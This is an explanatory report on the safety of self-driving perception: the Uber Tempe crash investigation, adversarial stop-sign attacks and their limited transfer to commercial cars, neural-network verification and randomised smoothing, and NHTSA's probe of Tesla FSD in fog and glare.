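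It is uncertain whether the classifier alone was at fault. In one passage, the final report attributes the failure to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian to her distance from a crosswalk and a design that did not account for jaywalking. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes this as a fixed restriction that let the software classify people as pedestrians only near crosswalks. Elsewhere, the report treats the wrong class as a recognition error and the missing goal as a separate limitation. The second account fits better with the software's rule for people away from a crosswalk, which let it predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Without the code, outsiders can't determine whether a rule also affected the classification.

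Investigators depended heavily on Uber for this evidence. Volvo's recorders confirmed the car's movements, but the object classes and predicted paths came only from Uber's system. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the three-person group that examined the automation consisted of a Board investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit and a Volvo adviser.

Uber also replayed the crash data through its September 2018 software. This version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking with more than 4 seconds left. Uber had changed several things at once, though, so the replay doesn't show whether keeping the tracking history would have been enough without better classification.

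### What an end-to-end system would have left

If an end-to-end system had been driving, investigators might still have had the sensor recordings, the car's movements and the network's planned path at each moment. They could have seen that the planned path continued towards Herzberg, but without a list of objects they could not have told whether the network had detected her. Written reasons from a driving model would have helped only if they accurately reflected how the model made its decisions.

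Replaying the recordings through the car's software would have been the best way to find out more. Investigators could have edited the recordings to remove the bicycle or put Herzberg in a crosswalk, then checked whether the planned path changed, much as Pomerleau tested ALVINN with altered pictures. They would have needed the exact software version from the crash and Uber's help to run it.

The Tempe system's separate object classes made the crash easier to diagnose, but they also contributed to it, because the system discarded an object's history when its label changed. An end-to-end system needn't have such a rule.

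US crash-reporting rules in 2026 did little to guarantee a readable log. A standing order from NHTSA requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance systems. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, a crash must be reported if the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital or set off an air bag, among other triggers. The version in force since June 2025 narrowed the duty for driver-assistance systems. Companies no longer have to report a crash involving one of these systems only because the car needed towing, a change Consumer Reports objected to.

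These conditions determine which crashes a company must report, but they don't require its software to produce a list of objects that investigators can read. Federal plans for new rules also focused on how the cars behave. The Office of Management and Budget listed a proposal to seek comment on repeatable tests for automated vehicles, and Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the government was developing safety requirements for their behaviour on the road.

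## Altered stop signs and the attempt to prove that a network is robust

In the seconds before the Tempe crash, Uber's software changed its classification of the same woman several times. Researchers can cause classification errors deliberately by altering a picture so slightly that a person may not notice. A network that classified the original correctly then gives a wrong answer for the altered picture, which is called an adversarial example. Ordinary test scores are a poor measure of this weakness, because nobody chose the test pictures to cause errors. Some researchers have therefore tried to prove that no small change to a picture can alter a network's answer.

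### How small changes add up

The simplest picture classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "stop sign" if the total is above zero. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, one each for red, green and blue in every pixel. Suppose every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. An attacker raises each value with a positive weight by one grey level out of 255 and lowers the others by one. Each change adds 0.001 to the total, so together they raise it by about 150. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the total would typically move by only about 0.4.

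*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) gives the general form. Changing the inputs by η changes their weighted sum by w · η, where w is the vector of weights. If no input may change by more than ε, the sum increases most when η = ε sign(w).

A neural network has no single list of weights for its pixels, so an attacker uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's error would rise if each pixel value rose slightly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), gave this formula for the changes:

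η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the measure of error that training reduces by adjusting those weights. The attack changes the pixels to increase J, which takes about as much computation as one training step. One network misclassified 89.4% of the pictures altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. It was therefore very poorly calibrated on these pictures, meaning that its confidence did not match how often it was right, and a car could not have used low confidence as a warning.

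Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the linear classifier above. Later work casts doubt on whether this is the full explanation. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. Such a network is exactly linear as long as no unit switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units usually do switch between the original picture and the altered one, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The linear classifier's sum explains why an attacker gains so much from having many pixels to change, but deep networks must also fail for other reasons.

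### Stickers on a stop sign

A camera may not register a change of one grey level on a real sign, so Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, used visible changes that a passer-by might take for graffiti. They designed each pattern to work from many distances and angles, and tested it on two small sign classifiers of their own. One was trained on 17 kinds of US sign and classified 91% of its test pictures correctly. The other was trained on German signs, with US stop signs swapped in, and classified 95.7% correctly.

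For the laboratory test, the researchers photographed each altered stop sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) away. For the drive-by test, they filmed each sign with a phone on a car that approached from about 250 feet (76 m) at up to 20 mph, and ran the classifier on every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the speed limit they had chosen in advance.

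| Alteration | Classifier | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | US | 15 of 15 | 100% of frames |
| Graffiti-style stickers | US | 10 of 15 | – |
| Abstract black and white stickers | US | 15 of 15 | 84.8% of frames |
| Abstract black and white stickers | German | 12 of 15 | 87.5% of frames |

The US classifier recognised the unaltered sign every time. The tests involved no planner or self-driving car, so the fault lay entirely in the perception network.

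The experiment was also easier for the attacker than a real road would be. The researchers had full access to the classifiers' weights, and they cropped each picture to the sign by hand. When they cropped at random instead, the abstract stickers caused the US classifier to misclassify the sign in 90% of cases and to output the chosen speed limit in about 70%. For the German classifier, the figures were 100% and about 60%.

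Before a car can classify a sign, a detector has to find it in the scene. One 2017 paper states its result in its title, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Eykholt and colleagues soon adapted their method to fool YOLO, a widely used detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported altered signs that consistently fooled one commercial car's perception system in real driving.

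### The same attacks on commercial cars

Results from one car may not apply to others. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent car models from leading brands and tried three published attacks on them, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. This time the goal was to hide a sign completely, so that the car would not show it on the driver's display. The cars' software is secret, so the researchers designed each pattern to fool a publicly available neural network and hoped it would fool the car too.

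They tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public network, three times each. In 28 of them, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, the attack succeeded every time, but both involved the stop sign and the same car, which still recognised altered speed-limit signs. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred from one research network to another.

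This may be partly because most of the cars keep a sign in memory after they stop detecting it. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. A tracker normally keeps an undetected object for three seconds at most, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed it.

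To hide a sign from a car with this kind of memory, an attack has to work throughout the approach. If it hides the sign in 90% of the car's looks, and the car gets 20 independent looks, it will hide the sign in all 20 only 12% of the time. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there. A fake sign that works in only 10% of looks has an 88% chance of working at least once in 20. Real looks aren't independent, as the runs of missed detections in the first section showed, so the true figures would be less extreme. But when Wang and colleagues allowed for memory, the success rate of some attacks that had seemed to work 50% to 90% of the time fell to 6.6% or less.

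Memory can't explain all of the attacks' failures, though, because the one car without it was never fooled. The only car that the attacks did fool had memory. The patterns may not have carried over to the other cars' networks. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, or whether the attacks' two successes were due to the perception network or to the code that handles its output.

The tests may also understate the danger on a real road. The researchers drove at 5 mph, and at that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 m to a sign. At 30 mph it takes less than four seconds, so it has far fewer chances to detect the sign. For any one combination, an attack that failed in all three attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, although 84 failures across 28 combinations make a high overall rate very unlikely.

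### Rain, blur and snow

Bad weather and camera movement also change pixels, though nobody picks the changes to cause an error. In the linear example, random changes moved the total almost 400 times less than deliberate ones of the same size. But natural corruptions are much larger than one grey level. Blur, for example, can change a value at the edge of a white letter on a red sign by 100 levels or more. Neighbouring pixels also change together, so their effects may not cancel out as those of random noise do.

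Researchers usually test for this by adding computer-generated rain, snow, fog or blur to labelled pictures at several strengths and recording how far accuracy falls at each. The result is an average over the conditions they chose to simulate, while an adversarial test searches for the worst case within a set limit. A good score on one test is therefore weak evidence about the other. For example, a network that resists every change of one grey level may still fail in snow, and training on snowy pictures does not guarantee that a network will withstand the gradient-sign attack.

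Simulated rain also tends to leave out drops on the lens, spray from lorries and reflections from a wet road, so a high score doesn't replace testing in real rain. The same applies to glare and fog, which played a part in the Tesla crashes discussed in the next section. Wang and colleagues ran their attack tests only on sunny afternoons, so their results don't cover rain, which might weaken a sticker's effect or make a sign that is already hard to read even harder to read.

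Accuracy can fall a long way even on clear pictures and without an attacker. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a traffic-sign network trained on German pictures that classified 96.5% of German test pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 88.2% on Belgian signs and 81.5% on Chinese ones, even though its developers had removed the types of sign that Germany doesn't have. The drop came from ordinary distribution shift.

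### Proving properties of an aircraft network

However many pictures are tested, there are always untested ones in between, but a proof can cover them all. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gave the best-known early demonstration of this approach on networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions.

An earlier version of ACAS Xu looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As a prototype replacement, engineers trained 45 small networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It chooses which of the 45 networks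 to use based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are no longer separated in height.

Each network has 300 units of the kind described above, which output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive one. A much smaller network shows how a proof can work. It takes a number x between 0 and 3, feeds x to one unit and x − 1 to another, and subtracts the second unit's output from the first's. Checking two cases proves that the result never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many possible inputs. The first unit always outputs x, because x is never negative. If x is 1 or less, the second unit outputs zero, so the result is x, which is at most 1. If x is more than 1, the second unit outputs x − 1, so the result is x − (x − 1), which is 1.

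With 300 units, each either on or off, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It searches for a counterexample, meaning an input within the stated ranges that breaks the property. It starts from a set of values that may be inconsistent, such as a unit with a negative input and a positive output, and repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a unit into separate "on" and "off" cases only after repairing it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of values that each unit can take, which often shows that a unit is always on or always off, like the first unit in the small example. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. If every remaining case leads to a contradiction, there is no counterexample and the property holds for every input within the stated ranges.

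Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties. Two require that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters where the other aircraft is directly ahead, and Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks it checked. It proved another property, which concerns distant, slower aircraft, for 41 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on four others. For the eighth property, it found a fault, an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the original table, and the engineers planned to retrain that network.

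A failed check can also mean that the property was wrong. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks, but the researchers later accepted this behaviour because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

The proofs cover only the advice, so they don't show that two aircraft following it will miss each other. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic to save time. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors but acknowledged that this didn't fully guarantee the results.

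### What verification tools could handle in 2026

Verification tools have improved a great deal since then. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower limits for each unit over a whole range of inputs, and splits the problem into smaller ones wherever those limits are too loose. It had these results on ACAS Xu and five sets of image checks:

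| Network | Checks | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Cut-down YOLO detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifiers trained to be provable | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, so size alone no longer rules out a proof. But each image check covers only one picture and small changes to it. For the traffic-sign classifiers, the tools checked whether the answer stayed the same when every pixel value could change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 grey levels. No tool proved this for any of the nine pictures at any limit. The sets also differ in difficulty, and some organisers removed the easy cases from theirs, so the table doesn't rank the networks by safety.

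The YOLO result is the closest to driving. The detector passed a check if at least one of its boxes still found the same object after any allowed change to the picture. But its input was a single 52-by-52-pixel picture, and its main network was much smaller than the original. The six-camera detector in the first section takes in 400 times as many values.

Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. One such network, which recognizes ten kinds of object, classified 83.5% of its test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, a tool could prove that the classification was correct and would stay so under any change of up to 2 grey levels. For changes of up to 8 levels, a network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly and had proofs for 35.5%.

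The tools themselves can be wrong. Eight of the thirteen in the competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and even the winner did so once. The organisers therefore include some checks whose answers they already know. According to Ladner and colleagues, a longer-term goal is to require tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

### A guarantee from random noise

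Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without any analysis of the network's weights. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) is the standard reference. The method makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every value in each copy, and takes the network's most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the winning answer, and p is more than half, no change smaller than this radius can alter the result:

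radius = σΦ⁻¹(p)

A share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the network labels 99% of the noisy copies "stop sign". In the worst case, the other 1% all lie beyond a flat boundary Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33 standard deviations from the original picture. If an attacker moves the picture to that boundary, half of its noisy copies fall on each side and "stop sign" loses its majority. Any smaller move leaves the majority intact.

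For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The radius limits the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture alters each value by 1.16 ÷ √150,528, or about 0.003, which is about three-quarters of one grey level out of 255.

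An attacker may instead concentrate the change in one place. If a sticker covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each of their 1,200 values by half the full range, the change has a size of about 17, or 15 times the radius. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover stickers like those on the stop sign.

A noise level of σ = 0.5 is half the range from black to white, so the network has to recognise signs in extremely grainy pictures, which usually lowers its accuracy. The method is also slow, because it has to estimate p from a sample. Even if the network gives the same answer for every noisy copy, it takes 688 copies to be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99. For six cameras at ten frames a second, the network would have to run more than 41,000 times a second.

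Smoothing requires only the network's outputs, so it has the great advantage of working on a network of any size, however opaque. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains that other kinds of noise give guarantees against other kinds of change.

### No formal definition of a pedestrian

Faster tools and larger radii would not solve a deeper problem, which is that nobody can define "pedestrian" the way Katz and colleagues defined "near and approaching from the left", as ranges for five numbers. The six-camera detector takes in about 3.2 million values at a time, and no known formula separates the combinations that show a pedestrian from those that don't. This is why engineers train networks on labelled examples. If they had a formula good enough to check a detector against, the car could use it instead of the detector.

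Proofs about images therefore show instead that the answer stays the same when a particular picture changes slightly. A network that answered "no pedestrian" to every picture would pass every such check, and a detector that consistently misses people in dark clothes might too. Counting only correct answers, as in the accuracy figures above, avoids this problem for labelled pictures but not for the new ones a car encounters on the road. A network can also pass while relying on a shortcut. ALVINN could have been provably robust to a change of one grey level while still steering by its patch of grass, because such a change would have left the grass in place.

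Some researchers have tried to describe more realistic changes. One set of checks in the competition covers small movements of a camera in an indoor scene, and the best tools proved 93 of the 100. But these movements are around a hundredth of a millimetre, while a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m between frames if its camera records ten frames a second.

Another set uses a second network that generates pictures of a vehicle at a specified distance ahead. The engineer can then write the property in terms of distance instead of pixels, and a proof covers every picture the generator makes from a given range of inputs. The best tools settled 20 of these 21 checks, 12 of them by finding a counterexample. However, the generator is also an opaque network, and a proof about its pictures applies to a real road only if they include what a camera would record there, which again has to be judged by testing.

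Engineers can still write partial requirements, for example that a detected pedestrian must not vanish from one frame to the next. For the rest, they have to rely on test results and argue that the tests are good enough, as the developers of the pedestrian detector SMIRK did in a safety case discussed later.

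## Tesla's camera-only system in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), uses only cameras to perceive the road. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when it fails. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating crashes in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust impaired the cameras. In the crashes the agency has reviewed, FSD either didn't detect the impairment or warned the driver only immediately before impact.

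### Nine crashes and a late warning

NHTSA opened investigation PE24031, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), into about 2.4 million vehicles after four crashes. One crash killed a pedestrian. It happened in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023 and involved a Model Y, according to Tom's Guide's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' mode now under federal investigation after fatal crash*.

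By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, one of them fatal and another with a reported injury. NHTSA then began a more thorough investigation, an engineering analysis (EA26002) of about 3.2 million vehicles, and started examining six more incidents. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* explains that the agency has to go through this stage before it can pursue a safety recall. In 2024 NHTSA was asking whether FSD reacts properly to poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) focuses more specifically on whether FSD detects that its camera view has deteriorated and gives the driver enough time to respond.

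When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it developed a "degradation detection system" to detect poor camera visibility and alert the driver. NHTSA found that the system missed common conditions that reduce visibility or alerted the driver too late. At 65 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard (7 m/s²) needs about 104 m to stop. The alert therefore has to come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle, and earlier if the driver is looking elsewhere.

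Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. FSD also failed to recognise the poor visibility in time, so perception failed in two ways. Outsiders can't tell whether the planner or a fixed rule also contributed. They also can't tell from NHTSA's summaries whether FSD detected the pedestrian it hit in Rimrock.

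Tesla reported the Rimrock crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. This claim is weak because an earlier alert might count as an effect even if the car still crashed. Tesla didn't make even this claim about the other six crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

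Nine crashes may well be an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes with FSD uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. In a separate audit, NHTSA (2025) was examining why Tesla had submitted other crash reports late. Tesla blamed a data collection problem that it said it had fixed. Even with a complete count, calculating a crash rate would require the number of miles FSD had driven in fog, glare and dust.

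### What NHTSA demanded in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, contains 24 requests. Several concern two versions of the software that is supposed to detect poor visibility, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each version, NHTSA asks for the size of the training and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, the triggering threshold, and counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms. These requests suggest that both versions are trained classifiers, which would mean Tesla uses one opaque model to detect when poor visibility makes another unreliable.

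NHTSA also asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and which kinds of poor visibility it can't recognise at all. It asked about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, including any resulting increase in missed detections. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. The agency wants to know why, and whether anyone tested the effect on drivers.

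Drivers may also have expected too much of the system. When someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asked whether this and 14 other public examples match what the system was designed to do and how it has performed in tests.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, with fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to respond fully. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight answers, including the details of each crash, but not for the failsafe's error counts. Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep answers confidential, so the public may never see those counts.

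The investigation still appeared to be open in early December 2026. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, from the Chinese motoring column 试驾备忘录 (2026), treated it as ongoing on 5 December, though the site labels the article as AI-generated. NHTSA usually finishes an engineering analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, so this one would be due by about September 2027.

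### Tesla's case for cameras alone

According to 试驾备忘录, Musk's main argument is that sensors can contradict each other, and that the resulting confusion is more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor. Tesla fitted its own high-resolution radar to some Model S and Model X cars, but dropped it because the company thought it added more noise than signal.

Conflict between sensors is a real problem. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1% of obstacles and each raise a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes, independently. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only 0.01% of obstacles but brakes for nothing in about 2% of empty scenes. If it brakes only when both do, the two figures swap. Getting this balance wrong can be dangerous, as in Tempe, where Uber's software delayed emergency braking because of false alarms.

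Designers can give radar more weight in fog and cameras more weight when reading signs. Disagreement between sensors is also useful because it shows that at least one is wrong. If radar reports a large object 60 m ahead and the cameras show an empty road, the car has reason to slow down even before it is clear which is right. A camera-only car avoids having to resolve this conflict, but it also gets no warning from radar that its cameras may have missed something.

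According to NHTSA, Tesla has said publicly, including on an April 2025 earnings call, that a breakthrough it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The term probably means that the network receives the sensor's raw brightness readings instead of a processed picture. Processing a picture for human viewing discards fine differences in very bright and very dark areas, so raw readings could well help a network detect a car against a low sun. They can't restore detail where light has pushed a pixel to its maximum value, because the reading there is the same whatever lies behind the glare.

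Fog is a different problem, because it scatters light before it reaches the camera. A standard approximation gives the contrast that remains between a dark object and its background:

remaining contrast = e^(−3d/V)

Here d is the distance to the object and V is the visibility, the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. With a visibility of 100 m, an object 50 m away keeps 22% of its contrast and one 80 m away keeps 9%. Raw readings might preserve some of these faint differences, but beyond a certain distance the differences are too small to distinguish from the sensor's noise.

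NHTSA asked Tesla for a technical description of photon counting, test results, and an assessment of whether it would have improved detection in each crash. It also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents aren't public. Electrek reports that Tesla removed radar against the advice of its own engineers. None of this establishes that radar would have prevented the nine crashes. A car with radar could also have the defect NHTSA alleges, which is the failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver.

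### What a confidence score can tell

An obvious way to detect poor vision is to watch for falling confidence scores. This works only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of boxes scored 0.9 match real objects.

To measure calibration, testers usually sort the boxes into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that is correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of boxes in each group. Here is an invented example with 1,000 boxes from clear weather and 1,000 from fog:

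| Average confidence | Clear: boxes | Clear: correct | Fog: boxes | Fog: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 96% | 300 | 80% |
| 0.75 | 250 | 72% | 400 | 55% |
| 0.45 | 150 | 42% | 300 | 30% |

In clear weather the gaps are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.03, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.03, or 0.018. In fog it is 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.15, or 0.17, more than nine times as large. Fewer boxes are in the top group in fog, which shows that the scores fall, but not by enough to match the drop in accuracy.

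A test on ordinary driving would barely show this overconfidence in fog. If 2% of the boxes came from fog and the rest from clear weather, the combined ECE would be 0.019. Engineers can correct overconfidence by rescaling the scores to fit a set of labelled pictures, but a correction that fits clear weather won't fit fog.

Distribution shift often makes a network overconfident, because its accuracy can fall without a matching fall in its confidence. The traffic-sign network in the previous section, for example, was 15 percentage points less accurate on Chinese signs than on German ones. If it had been well calibrated on German signs and its average confidence had stayed the same, it would have been overconfident by 15 points on Chinese signs.

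Even perfect calibration wouldn't solve the problem in the Tesla crashes, because a detector assigns confidence scores only to the boxes it produces, and a vehicle it misses has no box. A detector could miss half the cars on a foggy road and still be perfectly calibrated on the other half.

### Ensembles and detectors of unfamiliar input

An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree on pictures that the training data covered well, but may disagree on unfamiliar ones. Suppose five networks output confidences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 that a blurred shape is a car. The average is 0.5, and the wide spread shows uncertainty that engineers would miss if they saw only the 0.9. But running five networks takes about five times as much computation as running one.

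Uncertainty can come from too few training examples or from the input itself. More training can reduce the first kind, and disagreement in an ensemble is mainly a sign of that kind. Thick fog also causes the second, because the image may contain no trace of the car ahead. All five networks might then agree, with high confidence, that the road is empty. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Synergistic Simplex* that uncertainty methods can flag unreliable outputs but don't guarantee safety.

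Software can also check for unfamiliar input by recording the typical range of a network's internal features on its training pictures and raising an alarm when a new picture falls far outside that range. However, this is an unreliable test of visibility. A lorry with a strange advertisement on its side may set off the alarm in a perfectly clear picture. If the training pictures included plenty of fog, a foggy picture may not set it off, even when the fog hides objects the network needs to detect.

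The system must determine from camera images whether a hazard would be visible if one were there. This is itself a perception task, since a grey, featureless area might be fog, an overcast sky or the back of a plain white lorry. A classifier for poor visibility is therefore also prone to misses, false alarms, shortcut learning and errors under distribution shift.

False alarms matter because poor visibility is rare. Suppose 1% of frames are foggy, and a classifier flags 95% of these but also 5% of clear frames. In 10,000 frames, it flags 95 of the 100 foggy ones and 495 of the 9,900 clear ones, so only 16% of its alarms are correct. Drivers would soon learn to ignore them. The manufacturer can raise the threshold, shorten the alert or make it quieter, but each change makes drivers more likely to miss a real warning. NHTSA's questions about thresholds, false braking and the missing chime all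 relate to this trade-off between false alarms and missed warnings.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns confidence scores into a guarantee. Instead of one answer, the method gives a set of answers, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", that contains the correct one at least, say, 99% of the time. It works with any network, and takes four steps:

1. Engineers set aside labelled examples that the network hasn't trained on, here 999 of them.
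2. For each example, they calculate 1 minus the network's confidence in the correct answer. A high result means that the network did badly.
3. They sort the results and take the 990th smallest as the limit. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new object, they include every class for which 1 minus the confidence is at most 0.8, which means every class with a confidence of at least 0.2.

If the new object comes from the same conditions as the 999 examples, its result is equally likely to fall at any rank among the 1,000. It has a 99% chance of ranking among the first 990, so the set contains the correct class at least 99% of the time. This holds even if the network isn't calibrated, but a poor network produces larger sets.

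The guarantee holds only if new objects come from the same conditions as the examples used to calculate the limit, and distribution shift breaks that assumption. The guarantee is also an average over all objects. If 1% of objects appear in fog, the sets could contain the correct class for 99.5% of objects in clear weather and only 50% in fog and still reach 99% overall. Engineers could calculate a separate limit from foggy examples, but then the car would need to recognise fog to choose the right limit. Like a confidence score, a set of classes is available only for an object that the network has detected.

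### Why two sensors rarely fail independently

If a camera and a second sensor each miss 1 object in 1,000, it is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that both miss only 1 in a million. The general rule is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

The second factor is 1 in 1,000 only if the failures are independent. Suppose instead that 1% of driving is in fog, where each sensor misses 5% of objects, and that each misses about 1 in 2,000 the rest of the time. Each still misses 1 in 1,000 overall, so their separate test scores would look the same as before. The joint rate is quite different:

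| Assumption | Objects that both miss, per million |
|---|---|
| Failures fully independent | 1 |
| Fog affects both, but within fog they fail independently | About 25 |
| In fog, the second also misses half of what the first misses | About 250 |
| The second misses everything the first misses | 1,000 |

In the second row, fog accounts for 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 25 in a million, and all other driving for about 0.25 in a million. Testers would therefore learn almost nothing about the main risk from another million miles in clear weather. The camera and lidar detectors that Cao and colleagues compared showed a similar dependence, often missing the same objects.

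Sensors that work on different physics from cameras help. Radar waves about 4 mm long pass through fog with little loss because the droplets are only about a hundredth of a millimetre across. Lidar uses infrared light, which fog scatters much as it scatters visible light, so lidar helps more with darkness and glare than with thick fog. Radar captures shapes in less detail, and pedestrians reflect it more weakly than cars do. Many developers therefore combine cameras, radar and lidar, as Waymo does on its robotaxis.

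Adding more cameras helps least, because eight cameras facing the same fog can all fail for the same reason. Bansal and colleagues similarly note that redundant copies of software remain vulnerable to shared faults, and they recommend using different algorithms or sensors instead.

### A simpler system that can overrule the network

Engineers can also deal with an unreliable network by adding a simple, verifiable system that can override it. This is called runtime assurance, and Lui Sha, one of Bansal's co-authors, pioneered it with Simplex, a design for control systems.

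Perception Simplex, an earlier design that Bansal and colleagues build on, applies the idea to obstacle detection. The neural networks drive the car as usual. Alongside them, a conventional program groups lidar points into objects and checks whether anything is in the way. It doesn't try to recognise the object, which avoids the problem that nobody can formally define a pedestrian. Engineers can instead prove from the sensor's geometry that the program will detect any obstacle whose height y at distance x satisfies

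y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the program's settings. Taller obstacles are therefore detectable from further away.

This gives a maximum safe speed. With illustrative values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.2 m, the program is guaranteed to detect a 1 m tall obstacle from up to 40 m away. If the car takes half a second to respond and brakes at 7 m/s², it can stop within 40 m from about 73 km/h. Above that speed, it is no longer guaranteed to stop before reaching the obstacle.

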